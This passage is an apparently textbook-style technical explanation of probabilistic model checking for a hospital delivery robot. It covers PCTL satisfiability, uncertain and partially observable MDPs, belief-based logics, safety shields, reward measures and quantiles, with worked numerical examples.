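When a formula nests probability bounds, checking it on an MDP evaluates each P operator over all policies separately. Finding a single policy whose Markov chain satisfies the whole formula is therefore a different problem.

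### Whether any system can meet the requirement

A requirement may fail because the design is poor or because the requirement contradicts itself. The formula P≥0.95 [F≤10 *ward*] ∧ P≥0.1 [G ¬*ward*] is contradictory because the two events can't both happen, yet their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Some contradictions are harder to see. Suppose a robot must visit ward A with probability at least 0.7, visit ward B with probability at least 0.7, and avoid visiting both wards in the same run with probability at least 0.7. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but all three together are not, because the first two force the robot to visit both wards with probability at least 0.4, while the third allows at most 0.3.

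A formula is satisfiable if some system satisfies it. An algorithm can decide whether an LTL or CTL formula is satisfiable. Both logics are part of the modal μ-calculus, a larger logic in which every satisfiable formula has a model of size at most exponential in the formula's length.

PCTL has no such limit, and some satisfiable formulas have only infinite models. One example is

P>0 [G (¬*clear* ∧ P>0 [F *clear*])]

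where *clear* means that the robot has no deliveries waiting. The formula requires a positive probability that the backlog never clears although it always could. No finite Markov chain satisfies it, since runs on which the backlog always could clear but never does have total probability 0 there. The infinite backlog in which new orders arrive with probability 3/4 does satisfy it.

Researchers therefore ask separately whether a formula has a finite model and whether it has any model at all. Both questions stayed open for about 30 years. Chodil and Kučera (2024) proved in *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable* that no algorithm can decide whether a PCTL formula has a finite model. This holds even for formulas of the form φ ∧ P≥1 [G ψ], where the truth of φ and ψ in a state depends only on the states reachable in at most two transitions.

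The proof uses counter machines, simple computers that store whole numbers. For each machine, Chodil and Kučera construct a formula whose models must contain a state for every configuration that the machine reaches. The formula always has a model, and it has a finite one if and only if the machine reaches only finitely many configurations. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it reaches only finitely many.

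The 2024 formulas always have a model, so they do not show whether an algorithm can decide if a formula has one. Chodil and Kučera (2025) proved in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* that this problem is also undecidable, even if F and G are the only temporal operators. It is much harder than deciding whether a program halts, and even an algorithm that could look up whether any given program halts could not solve it.

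Chodil and Kučera's construction stores each counter value as a pair of probabilities. The main obstacle is that a PCTL formula constrains only averages of what happens later. If several states with the same labels replace one state, and their probabilities average out to the original ones, every earlier state still satisfies the same parts of the formula, but the replacements could represent the wrong counter values. To prevent this, the construction uses pairs that form the corners of a convex shape. A corner is never an average of other points in the shape, and further conditions in the formula keep the replacements within it.

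Model checking, which tests a PCTL formula against a given finite model, remains decidable despite both results. But they imply that if a nested requirement fails for every design engineers try, no general method can determine whether another design would satisfy it.

A partial method is to search for small models. Kučera (2026), in a talk on the finite case, points out that for any fixed n, an algorithm can decide whether a formula has a model with at most n states. Trying n = 1, 2, 3, ... will eventually find a finite model if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and there is no computable bound on model size at which it could safely stop. Finding no model with up to 20 states therefore does not show that the requirement is contradictory.

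Specification writers can avoid the problem by restricting their formulas. Satisfiability is decidable for PCTL formulas whose only probability bounds are 0 and 1. It is also decidable for formulas that depend on only a limited number of steps, which include many requirements with deadlines.

A list of LTL formulas with probability bounds can also be checked for consistency, as long as no bound is nested in another. For each possible labelling of the initial state, an algorithm can determine which combinations of true and false formulas a single run can produce. It then uses linear programming to look for probabilities of these combinations that add up to 1 and meet all the bounds. For the three requirements on wards A and B, it would find no such probabilities. Nesting should therefore be reserved for requirements that need it, such as a limit on the risk the robot may take.

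### Different failures under one bound

A bound on the probability of success counts every failed run equally. A cautious robot that tries the lift three times and then calls a porter delivers with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, and the corridor policy delivers with probability 0.978. Only the corridor policy meets a bound of 0.975, although all its failures are falls and the cautious robot never falls.

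The usual reply is to give each kind of failure its own bound:

P≥0.95 [F *ward*] ∧ P≤0.001 [F *hazard*]

The cautious robot satisfies both parts. The corridor policy fails the second, because its probability of a fall is 1/46, or about 0.022. This two-part requirement solves the problem if the designer can list the kinds of failure that matter and has an atomic proposition for each.

Separate bounds still do not show how failures are distributed. Suppose the corridor floor is wet on 2% of days, and a robot that always takes the corridor then succeeds with probability 0.46 instead of 0.978. Its overall probability of success is 0.98 × 0.978 + 0.02 × 0.46 ≈ 0.968, so it meets a bound of 0.95. On a wet day, however, more than half of its deliveries end in a fall. If the first step of the model determines whether the floor is wet, a nested bound detects the problem:

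P≥1 [X P≥0.95 [(¬*hazard*) U *ward*]]

This formula requires a success probability of at least 0.95 on both dry and wet days, and the corridor policy fails it.

The designer must also decide what counts as one run. If the hospital needs 30 deliveries a day, each with an independent success probability of 0.978, the chance of a day without a fall is only about 0.52. To get through 99% of days without a fall, the robot would need a success probability of about 0.9997 per delivery.

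None of these bounds depends on how bad a fall is. A designer can split *hazard* into *bump* and *fall* and limit each separately, but two falls still count the same even if one scratches the robot and the other injures a patient. The bounds also don't specify how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a fall. To make that trade, a designer has to assign numbers to both the delay and the fall.

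## Unknown probabilities and hidden states

All the success probabilities so far depend on the robot's transition table, which puts the risk of a fall in the corridor at exactly 0.02. Engineers rarely know such a number exactly, and the risk may depend on something the robot cannot see, such as a wet floor. Each uncertainty needs its own treatment:

| What is uncertain | Example | What a requirement can bound |
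|---|---|---|
| the outcome, with known odds | 2% of corridor attempts end in a fall | the probability of success |
| the odds themselves | the risk of a fall is somewhere between 1% and 5% | the lowest probability of success over all possible odds |
| the current state | the floor may be wet, and the sensor may be wrong | the robot's belief about the floor |

More trial runs improve estimates of unknown probabilities, and better sensors reveal more of a hidden state, but neither removes chance. A robot whose risk of falling is known to be 2% still falls in about 2% of its attempts.

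### Interval and convex MDPs

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. Any probabilities within the bounds are possible, as long as the outcomes of each action add up to 1. Suppose the risk h of a fall in the corridor lies anywhere in [0.01, 0.05], while the chance of a return to the depot stays at 0.08. The chance of arrival is then 0.92 − h, and a robot that always takes the corridor succeeds with probability

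(0.92 − h)/0.92,

which lies between 0.87/0.92 ≈ 0.946 and 0.91/0.92 ≈ 0.989. At the point estimate of h = 0.02, the policy meets a bound of 0.95 with a probability of 0.978. Its worst-case probability, the lowest over all models considered possible, is 0.946 and misses the bound. The policy fails as soon as h exceeds 0.046.

Intervals cannot express relationships between the probabilities of different outcomes, except that they add up to 1. Suppose the probability of a return is also uncertain and lies in [0.04, 0.12]. The worst case then combines a fall probability of h = 0.05 with a return probability of 0.12, and the probability of success drops to 0.83/0.88 ≈ 0.943. If the engineers also know that falls are at most a quarter as frequent as returns, h is at most 0.03 in the worst case, and the guaranteed probability of success rises to 0.85/0.88 ≈ 0.966.

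In a convex MDP, the possible distributions for each action can form any convex set, which means that every mixture of two possible distributions is also possible. Puggelli, Li and colleagues use duality results from convex optimization to check PCTL formulas on these models in polynomial time (*Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, 2013).

Intervals also arise when engineers divide a continuous floor plan into cells. A robot on the side of a cell nearest the stairs runs a higher risk than one on the far side, so no single probability is right for the whole cell. *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete Time Stochastic Systems* therefore turns a continuous stochastic system into an interval-valued Markov chain, or into an interval MDP if a controller can switch between modes. It then checks the result against PCTL formulas.

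### Worst-case value iteration

Value iteration computes the best probability of success by repeatedly updating an estimate for every state. The worst-case version adds a minimum over the possible probabilities p:

xₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σ p(s′) xₖ(s′)

Here a ranges over the actions available in s, and the sum is over all next states s′. The estimate is always 1 at the ward and 0 at the hazard, and it starts at 0 everywhere else.

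When the probabilities are given as intervals, finding the minimum only requires sorting the next states from the lowest estimate to the highest and giving each in turn as much probability as the bounds allow. For the corridor, this puts 0.05 on the hazard, 0.08 on the depot and 0.87 on the ward. If the robot always takes the corridor, the first three estimates are 0.87, 0.940 and 0.945, which are its worst-case probabilities of delivery within one, two and three minutes. Later estimates approach 0.946.

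The guarantee for the best five-minute policy, which tries the lift and then uses the corridor for the remaining two minutes, also drops. Its worst-case probability of success is now 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.940 ≈ 0.982, below the bound of 0.99 that it met at the point estimate.

Wider intervals can also change which action is best. In an example from the PRISM team's course slides, a robot can take two routes to a goal. Without uncertainty, the eastern route succeeds with probability 0.5 and the southern one with 0.45. The unknown probabilities on the eastern route may be off by up to e, but those of the southern route's first step by only e/4. In the slides, the eastern route has a worst-case success probability of 0.46 for e = 0.04 and is still the better choice. Solving the same equations for larger e shows that the southern route becomes better once e exceeds about 0.077.

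In *Control of Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Wolff (2014) extends the method to LTL. He combines the uncertain MDP with an automaton that tracks progress on the formula, and proves that the iteration converges to the highest worst-case probability of satisfying the formula.

Wolff also compares intervals with likelihood sets, which contain all transition probabilities that make the observed data sufficiently likely. In his test, a simulated robot had to visit three regions in order, avoid unsafe cells, and return home and stay there. Computing a policy took 0.47 seconds with point estimates, 4.7 seconds with intervals and 5.7 seconds with likelihood sets. He then fixed each policy and tested it under the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set. The likelihood policy had the highest probability of completing the task. The interval policy did less well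 because intervals only approximate the likelihood sets and include combinations of extreme values that are implausible given the data.

### What the worst case assumes

Worst-case value iteration picks the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This is correct only under rectangularity, the assumption that the probabilities for one state-action pair do not restrict those for another.

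The assumption that unknown probabilities are independent often fails in buildings. Suppose a robot needs a porter to open two doors, which it reaches at unrelated times. The porter spends an unknown share p of the shift near the east door and the rest near the west door, with p between 0.3 and 0.7. The robot gets through both doors with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.21. If the model treats the two doors' probabilities as independent, both can be 0.3 at once, and the guarantee falls to 0.09. This lower guarantee is still valid, but it could lead a designer to reject a robot that is good enough.

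The calculation may also let the probabilities change during a run. However, the risk of a fall, for example, may be unknown but the same on every attempt. Fixed and changing probabilities give the same worst case for reaching a target without a deadline, but their worst cases can differ when there are deadlines or general LTL formulas.

PRISM's slides show this with a robot that has to arrive in exactly two steps. It has an action that keeps it in place with probability p, for some p in [0.4, 0.6], and otherwise takes it to the goal. To arrive on time, the robot has to stay once and then move. If p is fixed, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. If p may change between steps, the worst case is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The robot's best alternative succeeds with probability 0.2, so value iteration, which lets p change between steps, selects the alternative. Repeating the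 action is better if p is fixed, but computing the worst case for fixed probabilities is hard in general.

Another assumption is that the engineers know which transitions are possible. Suppose one lift trip succeeds with a probability in [0.001, 0.9]. A robot that keeps trying still delivers with probability 1, even in the worst case. If the interval is [0, 0.9], the lift may never work, so the guaranteed probability of delivery drops to 0. Wolff excludes such jumps by requiring each transition to be either possible in every model considered or impossible in all of them. With a deadline, the guarantee does not jump, because a success rate of 0.001 is then almost as bad as 0.

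### Outcomes without probabilities

Sometimes engineers cannot justify even an interval for a probability. For example, a visitor may step into the robot's way, and no data exist on how often this happens. An MDP with set-valued transitions assigns probabilities to sets of next states, but not to the individual states within a set.

For example, the corridor might lead to the ward with probability 0.8, back to the depot with 0.08, to the hazard with 0.02, and to the set {ward, depot} with 0.1. The last case covers attempts in which a visitor is nearby and may block the robot. Worst-case value iteration uses the lowest value in each set, which here is the depot's. A robot that always takes the corridor therefore succeeds with probability x = 0.8 + 0.1x + 0.08x, so x = 0.8/0.82 ≈ 0.976.

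Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute policies for LTL formulas on MDPs with set-valued transitions. Tasks that go on forever are the difficult case. In an ordinary MDP, a planner can look for a group of states that the robot can stay within while visiting each one infinitely often. With set-valued transitions, such a group may not exist even where the map appears to contain one, because the unknown choices within the sets could keep the robot out of one state forever.

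The method again combines the model with an automaton, which marks some of the combined states as accepting. A run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. For each accepting state, the algorithm computes the best worst-case probability of reaching an accepting state again. It removes every accepting state where this probability is below 1 and repeats until there are none left to remove. Yu and colleagues call the result the winning region. It consists of the states from which the robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1 whatever happens within the sets. The planner then maximizes the worst-case probability of reaching this region.

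The test case was a robot in a grid of hexagonal cells. Its moves succeed with probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9, and even a successful move can end in one of several cells, depending on where in its current cell the robot starts. The robot had to visit three groups of base stations repeatedly and never enter an obstacle. On a 10-by-5 grid, the combined model had 800 states, of which 509 were in the winning region. The best worst-case probability was 0.85, and the policy took about ten seconds to compute. On a 20-by-10 grid, the computation took almost five minutes, or more than twelve with a more traditional type of automaton.

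In 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, the robot succeeded 868 times. This is weak evidence for the guarantee, though Yu and colleagues see it as confirmation. The simulations chose among the possible cells at random rather than in the worst way, so a success rate of about 0.85 or more was likely anyway. A run of 2,000 steps also cannot show that a robot will keep returning to its stations forever.

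### Learning intervals from data

Engineers can derive intervals from counts. If an outcome occurs in k of N independent attempts, Hoeffding's inequality states that its true probability lies within k/N ± δ with confidence 1 − γ, where

δ = √(ln(2/γ) / 2N).

To get one confidence level for the whole model, PRISM's slides divide the permitted error among all uncertain transitions. The robot's table has five such transitions, three for the corridor and two for the last stage of the lift route. An overall confidence of 95% permits a total error of 0.05, so each transition gets γ = 0.01.

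Suppose 1,000 corridor attempts result in 20 falls and 80 returns. Then δ ≈ 0.0515, so the probability of a fall is at most 0.0715 and the probability of arrival is at least 0.8485. In the worst case within these bounds, the probability of a return is 0.08, and the corridor policy succeeds with probability 0.8485/0.92 ≈ 0.922. Guaranteeing 0.95 would take about 3,900 attempts with the same frequencies. Because δ is inversely proportional to the square root of N, halving it takes four times as much data.

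Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals of the same width for rare and common outcomes, so it is a poor choice for rare events such as falls. For 20 falls in 1,000 attempts, an exact binomial interval at 95% confidence runs from about 0.012 to 0.031. If the return probability is known to be 0.08, this interval guarantees a success probability of at least about 0.966.

In a learned guarantee such as "success probability at least 0.922, with 95% confidence", the 95% means that if engineers repeated the data collection many times, at least 95% of the resulting models would contain the true probabilities. It does not mean that 95% of robots or days meet the bound. The guarantee also applies only to the conditions under which they collected the data, so it no longer holds if those conditions change, for example if the hospital waxes the floor.

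Giving each transition its own probability interval ignores links between transitions, such as when a wet floor makes several corridors slippery at once. A parametric model keeps these links by making the transition probabilities depend on the same unknown parameter. Badings (2025) develops methods that check such models by sampling parameter values. They work for any distribution of the parameters and give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with high confidence, the result holds for at least a certain share of the parameter values. In the simplest case, if 459 randomly chosen buildings all meet a requirement, we can be 99% confident that at least 99% of buildings do. This is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it allows a few buildings to fail.

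Badings also uses partial derivatives to measure how strongly a result depends on each parameter, which helps with learning from fewer samples. For the corridor policy, the success probability is 1 − h/(1 − r), where h is the chance of a fall and r is the chance of a return. At h = 0.02 and r = 0.08, a small error in h changes the result 46 times as much as an equal error in r, so engineers with a limited budget would gain more from measuring falls than returns.

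A robot can also learn unknown transition probabilities while it works on the task. Fu and Topcu's *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* gives a method for computing a policy whose probability of satisfying the specification is close to the best possible, with a confidence level that the designer chooses. The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the size of the MDP.

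### Hidden states and beliefs

So far, the robot has always known its current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it receives only observations. O(s′, a, z) is the probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′. From its actions and observations, the robot computes a belief b, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. After action a and observation z, the new belief in s′ is

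b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / C.

T(s, a, s′) is the transition probability, the sum runs over all previous states s, and C is the number that makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so a policy can choose actions based on the belief alone.

Suppose the corridor floor is wet with probability 0.2, drawn afresh at each attempt. The risk of a fall is 0.09 on a wet floor and 0.0025 on a dry one, so the average is the familiar 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. A sensor that is right 90% of the time checks the floor before the robot leaves the depot. It reads "dry" with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the belief in a wet floor after this reading is

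0.2 × 0.1 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027.

The risk of a fall is then 0.027 × 0.09 + 0.973 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0049.

| Reading | Probability of the reading | Belief in a wet floor | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "dry" | 0.74 | 0.027 | 0.0049 |
| "wet" | 0.26 | 0.692 | 0.063 |

The sensor lets the robot avoid the corridor when a fall is more likely. If the chance of a return is 0.08 on either floor, a robot that takes the corridor after a "dry" reading and the lift after a "wet" one delivers safely with probability 0.996. For a robot that has no sensor and always takes the corridor, the probability is 0.978. The sensor-based policy meets a bound of 0.99 and still uses the fast route in 74% of attempts.

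Because each attempt has a new floor state, the robot starts each one with a belief of 0.2 that the floor is wet. If the floor stayed wet or dry for hours, earlier readings would remain useful, and a second "dry" reading with an independent error would reduce that belief from 0.027 to 0.003.

### Logics whose atoms are statements about beliefs

Distribution temporal logic (DTL) adds atomic propositions about the belief to ordinary ones, such as *hazard*, which describe the true state. *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear-time version that evaluates formulas on a sequence of pairs, each containing the true state and the robot's belief at that moment. An atom states either that the true state belongs to a given set or that some function of the belief is negative. The temporal operators have the same meaning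 as in LTL.

If *enter* means that the robot is starting into the corridor, the formula

G (*enter* → b(*wet*) < 0.05)

requires the robot to enter only when its belief in a wet floor is below 5%. The policy that follows the sensor satisfies this on every run, because it enters only at a belief of 0.027. A robot without a sensor always has a belief of 0.2 and must use the lift.

Gaussian distribution temporal logic applies the same idea to continuous positions. The belief is a normal distribution, and the atoms concern its mean and covariance. Suppose a robot's estimated distance from the stairs is 80 centimetres, and the hazard zone extends 50 centimetres from them. The probability that the robot is inside the zone is about 0.001 if the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, and 0.067 if it is 20. Whether the robot meets a requirement that this probability stay below 0.01 therefore depends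 on the uncertainty of the estimate as well as the estimated position.

Belief formulas can also make a robot gather information. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot whose position sensor works well in light areas and poorly in dark ones. One specification requires it to stay in a region until its position estimate is accurate enough, move slowly whenever the estimate is poor, and reach a goal. Their planner, which scores plans with a risk measure on the belief, produces a path that slows down where the uncertainty is large, which an LTL formula about positions alone would not require.

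Ahmadi and colleagues use their logic to build a safety shield, which changes the actions of an existing policy as little as possible. The shield needs a function h(b) that is at least 0 exactly when the belief b is acceptable. For the corridor rule, h(b) could be 0.05 − b(*wet*). At each step, the shield allows only actions that keep h from falling too quickly, so h never becomes negative.

If the initial belief b₀ is unacceptable, a related condition makes h rise towards a small positive number ε. If each step multiplies the distance to ε by at most ρ, the belief becomes acceptable within log((ε − h(b₀))/ε) / log(1/ρ) steps. With h(b₀) = −0.3, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this bound is two steps. The shield runs during operation and needs no automaton, but the designer must find a suitable function h, and some action must satisfy the condition at each step.

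### No general method for the best policy

A POMDP has infinitely many possible beliefs even if it has only two states, so value iteration cannot keep a table with one entry for each belief. Ahmadi and colleagues cite proofs that, for POMDPs, maximizing reward over an unlimited time and finding a policy that satisfies a temporal logic specification are both undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance.

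The difficulty arises even when the observations contain no information. A policy is then a sequence of actions, and the POMDP behaves like a probabilistic finite automaton that takes this sequence as its input. No algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether it accepts some input with probability above 1/2, so no algorithm can decide for every robot without sensors whether some plan reaches its goal with probability above 1/2.

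One way around this is to limit the number of steps. A robot that makes ten decisions, each after one of two readings, can face at most 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 histories, so an algorithm can find the best policy, although the work grows quickly. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, the problem is PSPACE-complete for several robots that share all their observations, which makes it at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

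If a policy reaches a goal with probability above r, it also does so within some finite number of steps. A search with increasing step limits will therefore find such a policy if one exists, but it may never end if none does, like the search for a finite model of a PCTL formula.

Another way is to limit the policy's memory. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states, chooses an action from the current memory state, and updates that state after each observation. Together with the POMDP, it forms a finite Markov chain whose states each combine a true state with a memory state. An algorithm can check this chain against LTL or PCTL formulas over the true states. The policy "corridor after 'dry', lift after 'wet'" is one such controller and needs to store only the latest reading.

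Checking a controller is therefore much easier than finding the best policy. An algorithm can even try every controller that has a fixed number of memory states and never chooses at random. If all of them fail, one with more memory states may still succeed.

### Should a requirement apply to the belief or to the true state?

A belief can be reasonable and still wrong. In 1,000 attempts, the sensor will read "dry" about 740 times, and the floor will be wet in about 20 of these cases. In those 20 cases, the robot enters with a belief of 0.027 that the floor is wet, which satisfies the rule b(*wet*) < 0.05, but its actual risk of a fall is 9%. In about 80 other attempts, the floor is dry but the sensor reads "wet", so the rule keeps the robot out of a safe corridor.

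A designer might instead write G (*enter* → ¬*wet*), which is about the actual state of the floor. No robot that uses the corridor can guarantee this on every run, because it cannot directly observe whether the floor is wet. Ahmadi and colleagues' shield treats an atom about the true state as satisfied only when the robot's belief in it is exactly 1. With a 90% accurate sensor, the belief in a dry floor never reaches 1, so the shield would never let the robot enter the corridor. Requirements on the true state therefore need a bound on their probability. The belief rule needs no such bound, because the robot knows its own belief and can check the rule before every attempt.

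That advantage depends on the model being right, because an overconfident robot can satisfy its belief requirements and still have accidents. Suppose dirt has reduced the sensor's accuracy to 60%, but the robot still assumes 90%. After a "dry" reading, its belief in a wet floor is still 0.027, so the robot satisfies the rule every time. The true probability of a wet floor is now 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.143, and the risk of a fall is 0.015, three times what the robot calculates.

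Harm happens in the true state, so requirements about falls and deliveries should apply there, with a probability bound. Belief requirements suit decisions that depend on what the robot knows, such as whether to enter a corridor, slow down or call a porter. Distribution temporal logic has atoms of both kinds, so one formula with a probability bound in front can contain both requirements:

P≥0.99 [((¬*hazard*) U *ward*) ∧ G (*enter* → b(*wet*) < 0.05)]

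The policy that follows the sensor satisfies this formula if the sensor is 90% accurate. The bound on deliveries is necessary even with a perfect model, because a belief rule limits the risk of each attempt but not the total risk.

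## Costs and rewards along a run

A success probability doesn't reflect how long a delivery takes, and a delivery one minute past a deadline counts as a complete failure. The alternative is to measure the time, energy or money a run uses and put requirements on the total.

### Reward structures and totals

A reward structure assigns a non-negative number to each state and to each action in each state. A run accumulates the state's number for each step it spends there and the action's number each time the policy takes it. PRISM's *Costs and rewards* uses the word "reward" for all such numbers, including time and energy, which a designer wants to keep low.

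One model can have several reward structures. For the delivery robot, *time* assigns 1 to every action. A second structure, *energy*, could assign 4 watt-hours to an attempt at the corridor and 2 to a whole trip by lift. The table shows four common ways to total such numbers along a run, where cᵢ is the amount collected in step i, counting from 0.

| Total | Definition | Suitable mission |
|---|---|---|
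| Sum until a target | c₀ + … + cₙ₋₁, where the run first reaches the target after n steps | a single errand |
| Sum to a horizon | c₀ + … + cₖ₋₁ for a fixed k | a shift, or one battery charge |
| Discounted sum | c₀ + d c₁ + d² c₂ + …, with d between 0 and 1 | a task that someone may cancel at any time |
| Long-run average | the limit of (c₀ + … + cₙ₋₁)/n as n grows | a patrol without an end |

The choice of total can change the ranking of the routes. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the ward. With d = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.97 for the corridor and 0.73 for the lift. Discounting at this rate is equivalent to assuming a 10% chance, before each further minute, that the ward cancels the order. The lift scores higher only if d is above about 0.993, or a cancellation risk below about 0.7% per minute.

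The long-run average suits a robot that makes deliveries all day. If the robot is back at the depot as soon as a run ends, even after a fall, it averages 54 deliveries and 1.2 falls per hour using the corridor, and 14 deliveries per hour with no falls using the lift.

### Expected rewards in PCTL

In *Discrete-Time Rewards Model-Checked*, Andova, Hermanns and Katoen (2004) extended PCTL with constraints on either the reward a run accumulates or its expected value. They illustrated the extension on a protocol that assigns addresses in ad-hoc networks.

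A constraint on accumulated reward limits an until formula the way a deadline does. For example, the robot may have to deliver safely using at most 6 watt-hours, with probability at least 0.95. The lift policy meets this requirement because the budget covers three trips, and the probability that one of them succeeds is 0.973. The corridor policy does not, because it has enough energy for only one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.9.

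PRISM has an operator R for expected values. The formula R≤q [ρ] is true if the expected value of ρ is at most q, where ρ specifies one of the totals. In PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, F denotes the sum until a target is reached, and C≤k denotes the sum up to a horizon k. The target can also be an LTL formula that a run satisfies within finite time, so R≤20 [F (*A* ∧ F *B*)] requires the robot to take at most 20 minutes on average to visit ward A and then ward B.

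In 2010, the sum of rewards until a target was PRISM's only reward property without a time limit, according to the forum thread *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM* (Susu, 2010). The PRISM team added discounted rewards for Markov chains and MDPs in version 4.11 (October 2026).

The robot's expected time until the run ends follows from the same kind of equation as its success probability. An attempt at the corridor takes one minute and leads back to the depot with probability 0.08, so the expected time x satisfies

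x = 1 + 0.08x, which gives x = 1/0.92 ≈ 1.09 minutes.

For the lift, y = 3 + 0.3y gives y = 3/0.7 ≈ 4.29 minutes. The lift is slower than the corridor on average but uses less energy, with an expected 2.86 watt-hours compared with 4.35.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a bound on R in an MDP the same way as a bound on P, so it holds only if every policy meets it. The expected time until the run ends ranges from 1.09 to 4.29 minutes across policies, so a five-minute limit on it holds under every policy. A policy needs neither memory nor random choices to minimize or maximize the expected total cost or reward until a target is reached.

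### Two traps in expected time

The figure of 1.09 minutes includes runs that end in a fall. Suppose an engineer changes the robot so that it falls in the corridor whenever it would have turned back. The expected time until the run ends drops from 1.09 minutes to 1, although one delivery in ten now ends in a fall. On the wet floor, where more than half the deliveries fail, the expected time is still 1.09 minutes, because the robot turns back no more often than on a dry floor.

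The second trap is to ask instead for the expected time to reach the ward. In PRISM, the expected sum until a target is infinite if the probability of reaching the target is below 1. The corridor policy therefore scores infinity and the lift policy 4.29 minutes. A corridor with a one-in-a-billion risk of a fall would also score infinity, so this measure cannot rank policies that carry any risk.

PRISM's developers describe this as a design choice. A run that never reaches its goal usually keeps accumulating cost. For example, a patient keeps waiting if the medicine never comes. Inria's *Reward estimation for MDPs* describes a tool that instead counts the reward up to the last state of a run that misses the target. Under that convention, if the run stops at the fall, the corridor again scores 1.09 minutes, which is the same problem as in the first trap.

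In a search over policies, the minimum expected time to reach the ward is finite if some policy reaches it with probability 1. The lift policy does, and PRISM returns that policy and its expected time of 4.29 minutes. The maximum expected time is finite only if every policy reaches the ward with probability 1. At least one policy here does not, so the maximum is infinite.

One remedy is to state two requirements:

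P≥0.97 [(¬*hazard*) U *ward*] ∧ R≤2 [F (*ward* ∨ *hazard*)]

The corridor policy meets both requirements, while the robot that never turns back fails the first and the lift policy fails the second. Another remedy is to add a penalty for a fall. The two routes have equal expected costs when the penalty is about 147 minutes, so the choice of penalty determines how cost is traded against probability.

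### The budget that is enough in most runs

An expected value can be a poor guide to how much time to allow. The lift takes 4.29 minutes on average, but 30% of deliveries take six minutes or more. A hospital that wants to promise a delivery time needs a quantile, the shortest time that is enough with a given probability. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) introduced quantiles to model checking. There, a quantile is the smallest r such that, with probability at least p, a run reaches the target before its accumulated reward exceeds r.

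For safe delivery, the quantiles in minutes are:

| Required probability | Always corridor | Always lift | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | none | 12 | 5 |

A porter who always takes five minutes is slower on average than the lift policy, but needs a smaller time budget for any required probability above 0.7. A quantile also gives the corridor policy a finite score despite its risk of a fall, if the required probability is at most the policy's success probability of 0.978.

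One way to find a quantile is to compute the probability of success for every budget up to some limit k and pick the smallest budget whose probability is high enough. If there is none, the computation has to start again with a larger k. *Algorithms for reachability problems on stochastic Markov reward models* (2021) suggests setting k to the expected reward plus a multiple of the variance. For the lift policy, adding the variance once gives k ≈ 9.8 minutes, which is enough to find the 0.95 quantile, nine minutes. The method assumes that the system reaches the target with probability 1. For the corridor policy and a required probability of 0.99, no limit is large enough, so it makes sense to compute the overall success probability first.

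Ummels and Baier give an exponential-time algorithm for quantiles in MDPs. For Markov chains, their algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning its running time can grow with the values of the numbers in the model, not just their number of digits.

A quantile does not depend on what happens in the remaining runs. The corridor's 0.95 quantile of two minutes would be the same whether the other runs all ended in a fall or all took an hour.

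### Accumulated values inside a formula

A requirement may also concern the total at every point of a run. For example, a robot's battery must never run out on the way, even if the robot would recharge later. *Temporal specifications with accumulative values* (Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) adds statements about such totals to temporal logic. Sum(v) ≥ c means that the values of a variable v from the start of the run to the current point add up to at least c. Avg(v) ≥ c means that their average is at least c.

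If *charge* is the energy gained or lost in each step and the battery starts with 100 units, the formula

AG (Sum(*charge*) ≥ −100)

means that the battery never runs out on any run. Boker and colleagues also allow accumulation that starts and stops at chosen events, which can express a limit on the average waiting time between a request and a grant.

Whether an algorithm can check these formulas depends on the temporal operators. Model checking is decidable for the part of CTL that has only EX, EF, AX and AG, but adding EG or EU makes it undecidable. This is because accumulated sums can act as the unbounded counters of a simple computer. With EU, a formula can require every test of a counter along a run to have the correct result, so it can express that the computer halts. EF constrains only the point where a run arrives, so a formula with nested EFs tests the sums at a fixed number of points.

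LTL also becomes undecidable if it includes sums or averages up to the current point, but it remains decidable with long-run averages over a whole infinite run, such as "at least one delivery every five minutes on average". A battery gauge in whole percent can be modelled as a counter in the state, which avoids undecidability.

### Gliders that must keep their height

In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic for Motion Planning with Resource Threshold Constraints*, Yoo, Fitch and Sukkarieh study gliders that gain height from rising air and must stay within an altitude range. They point out that the reward operators of PCTL compute expected values, which cannot show whether a run ever left the range. Their logic, RT-PCTL, adds an initial resource value and a permitted range to the probability operator, and a run fails as soon as the resource leaves that range. The resource can be any real number,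 which avoids rounding to whole units, since rounding can hide dangerous values.

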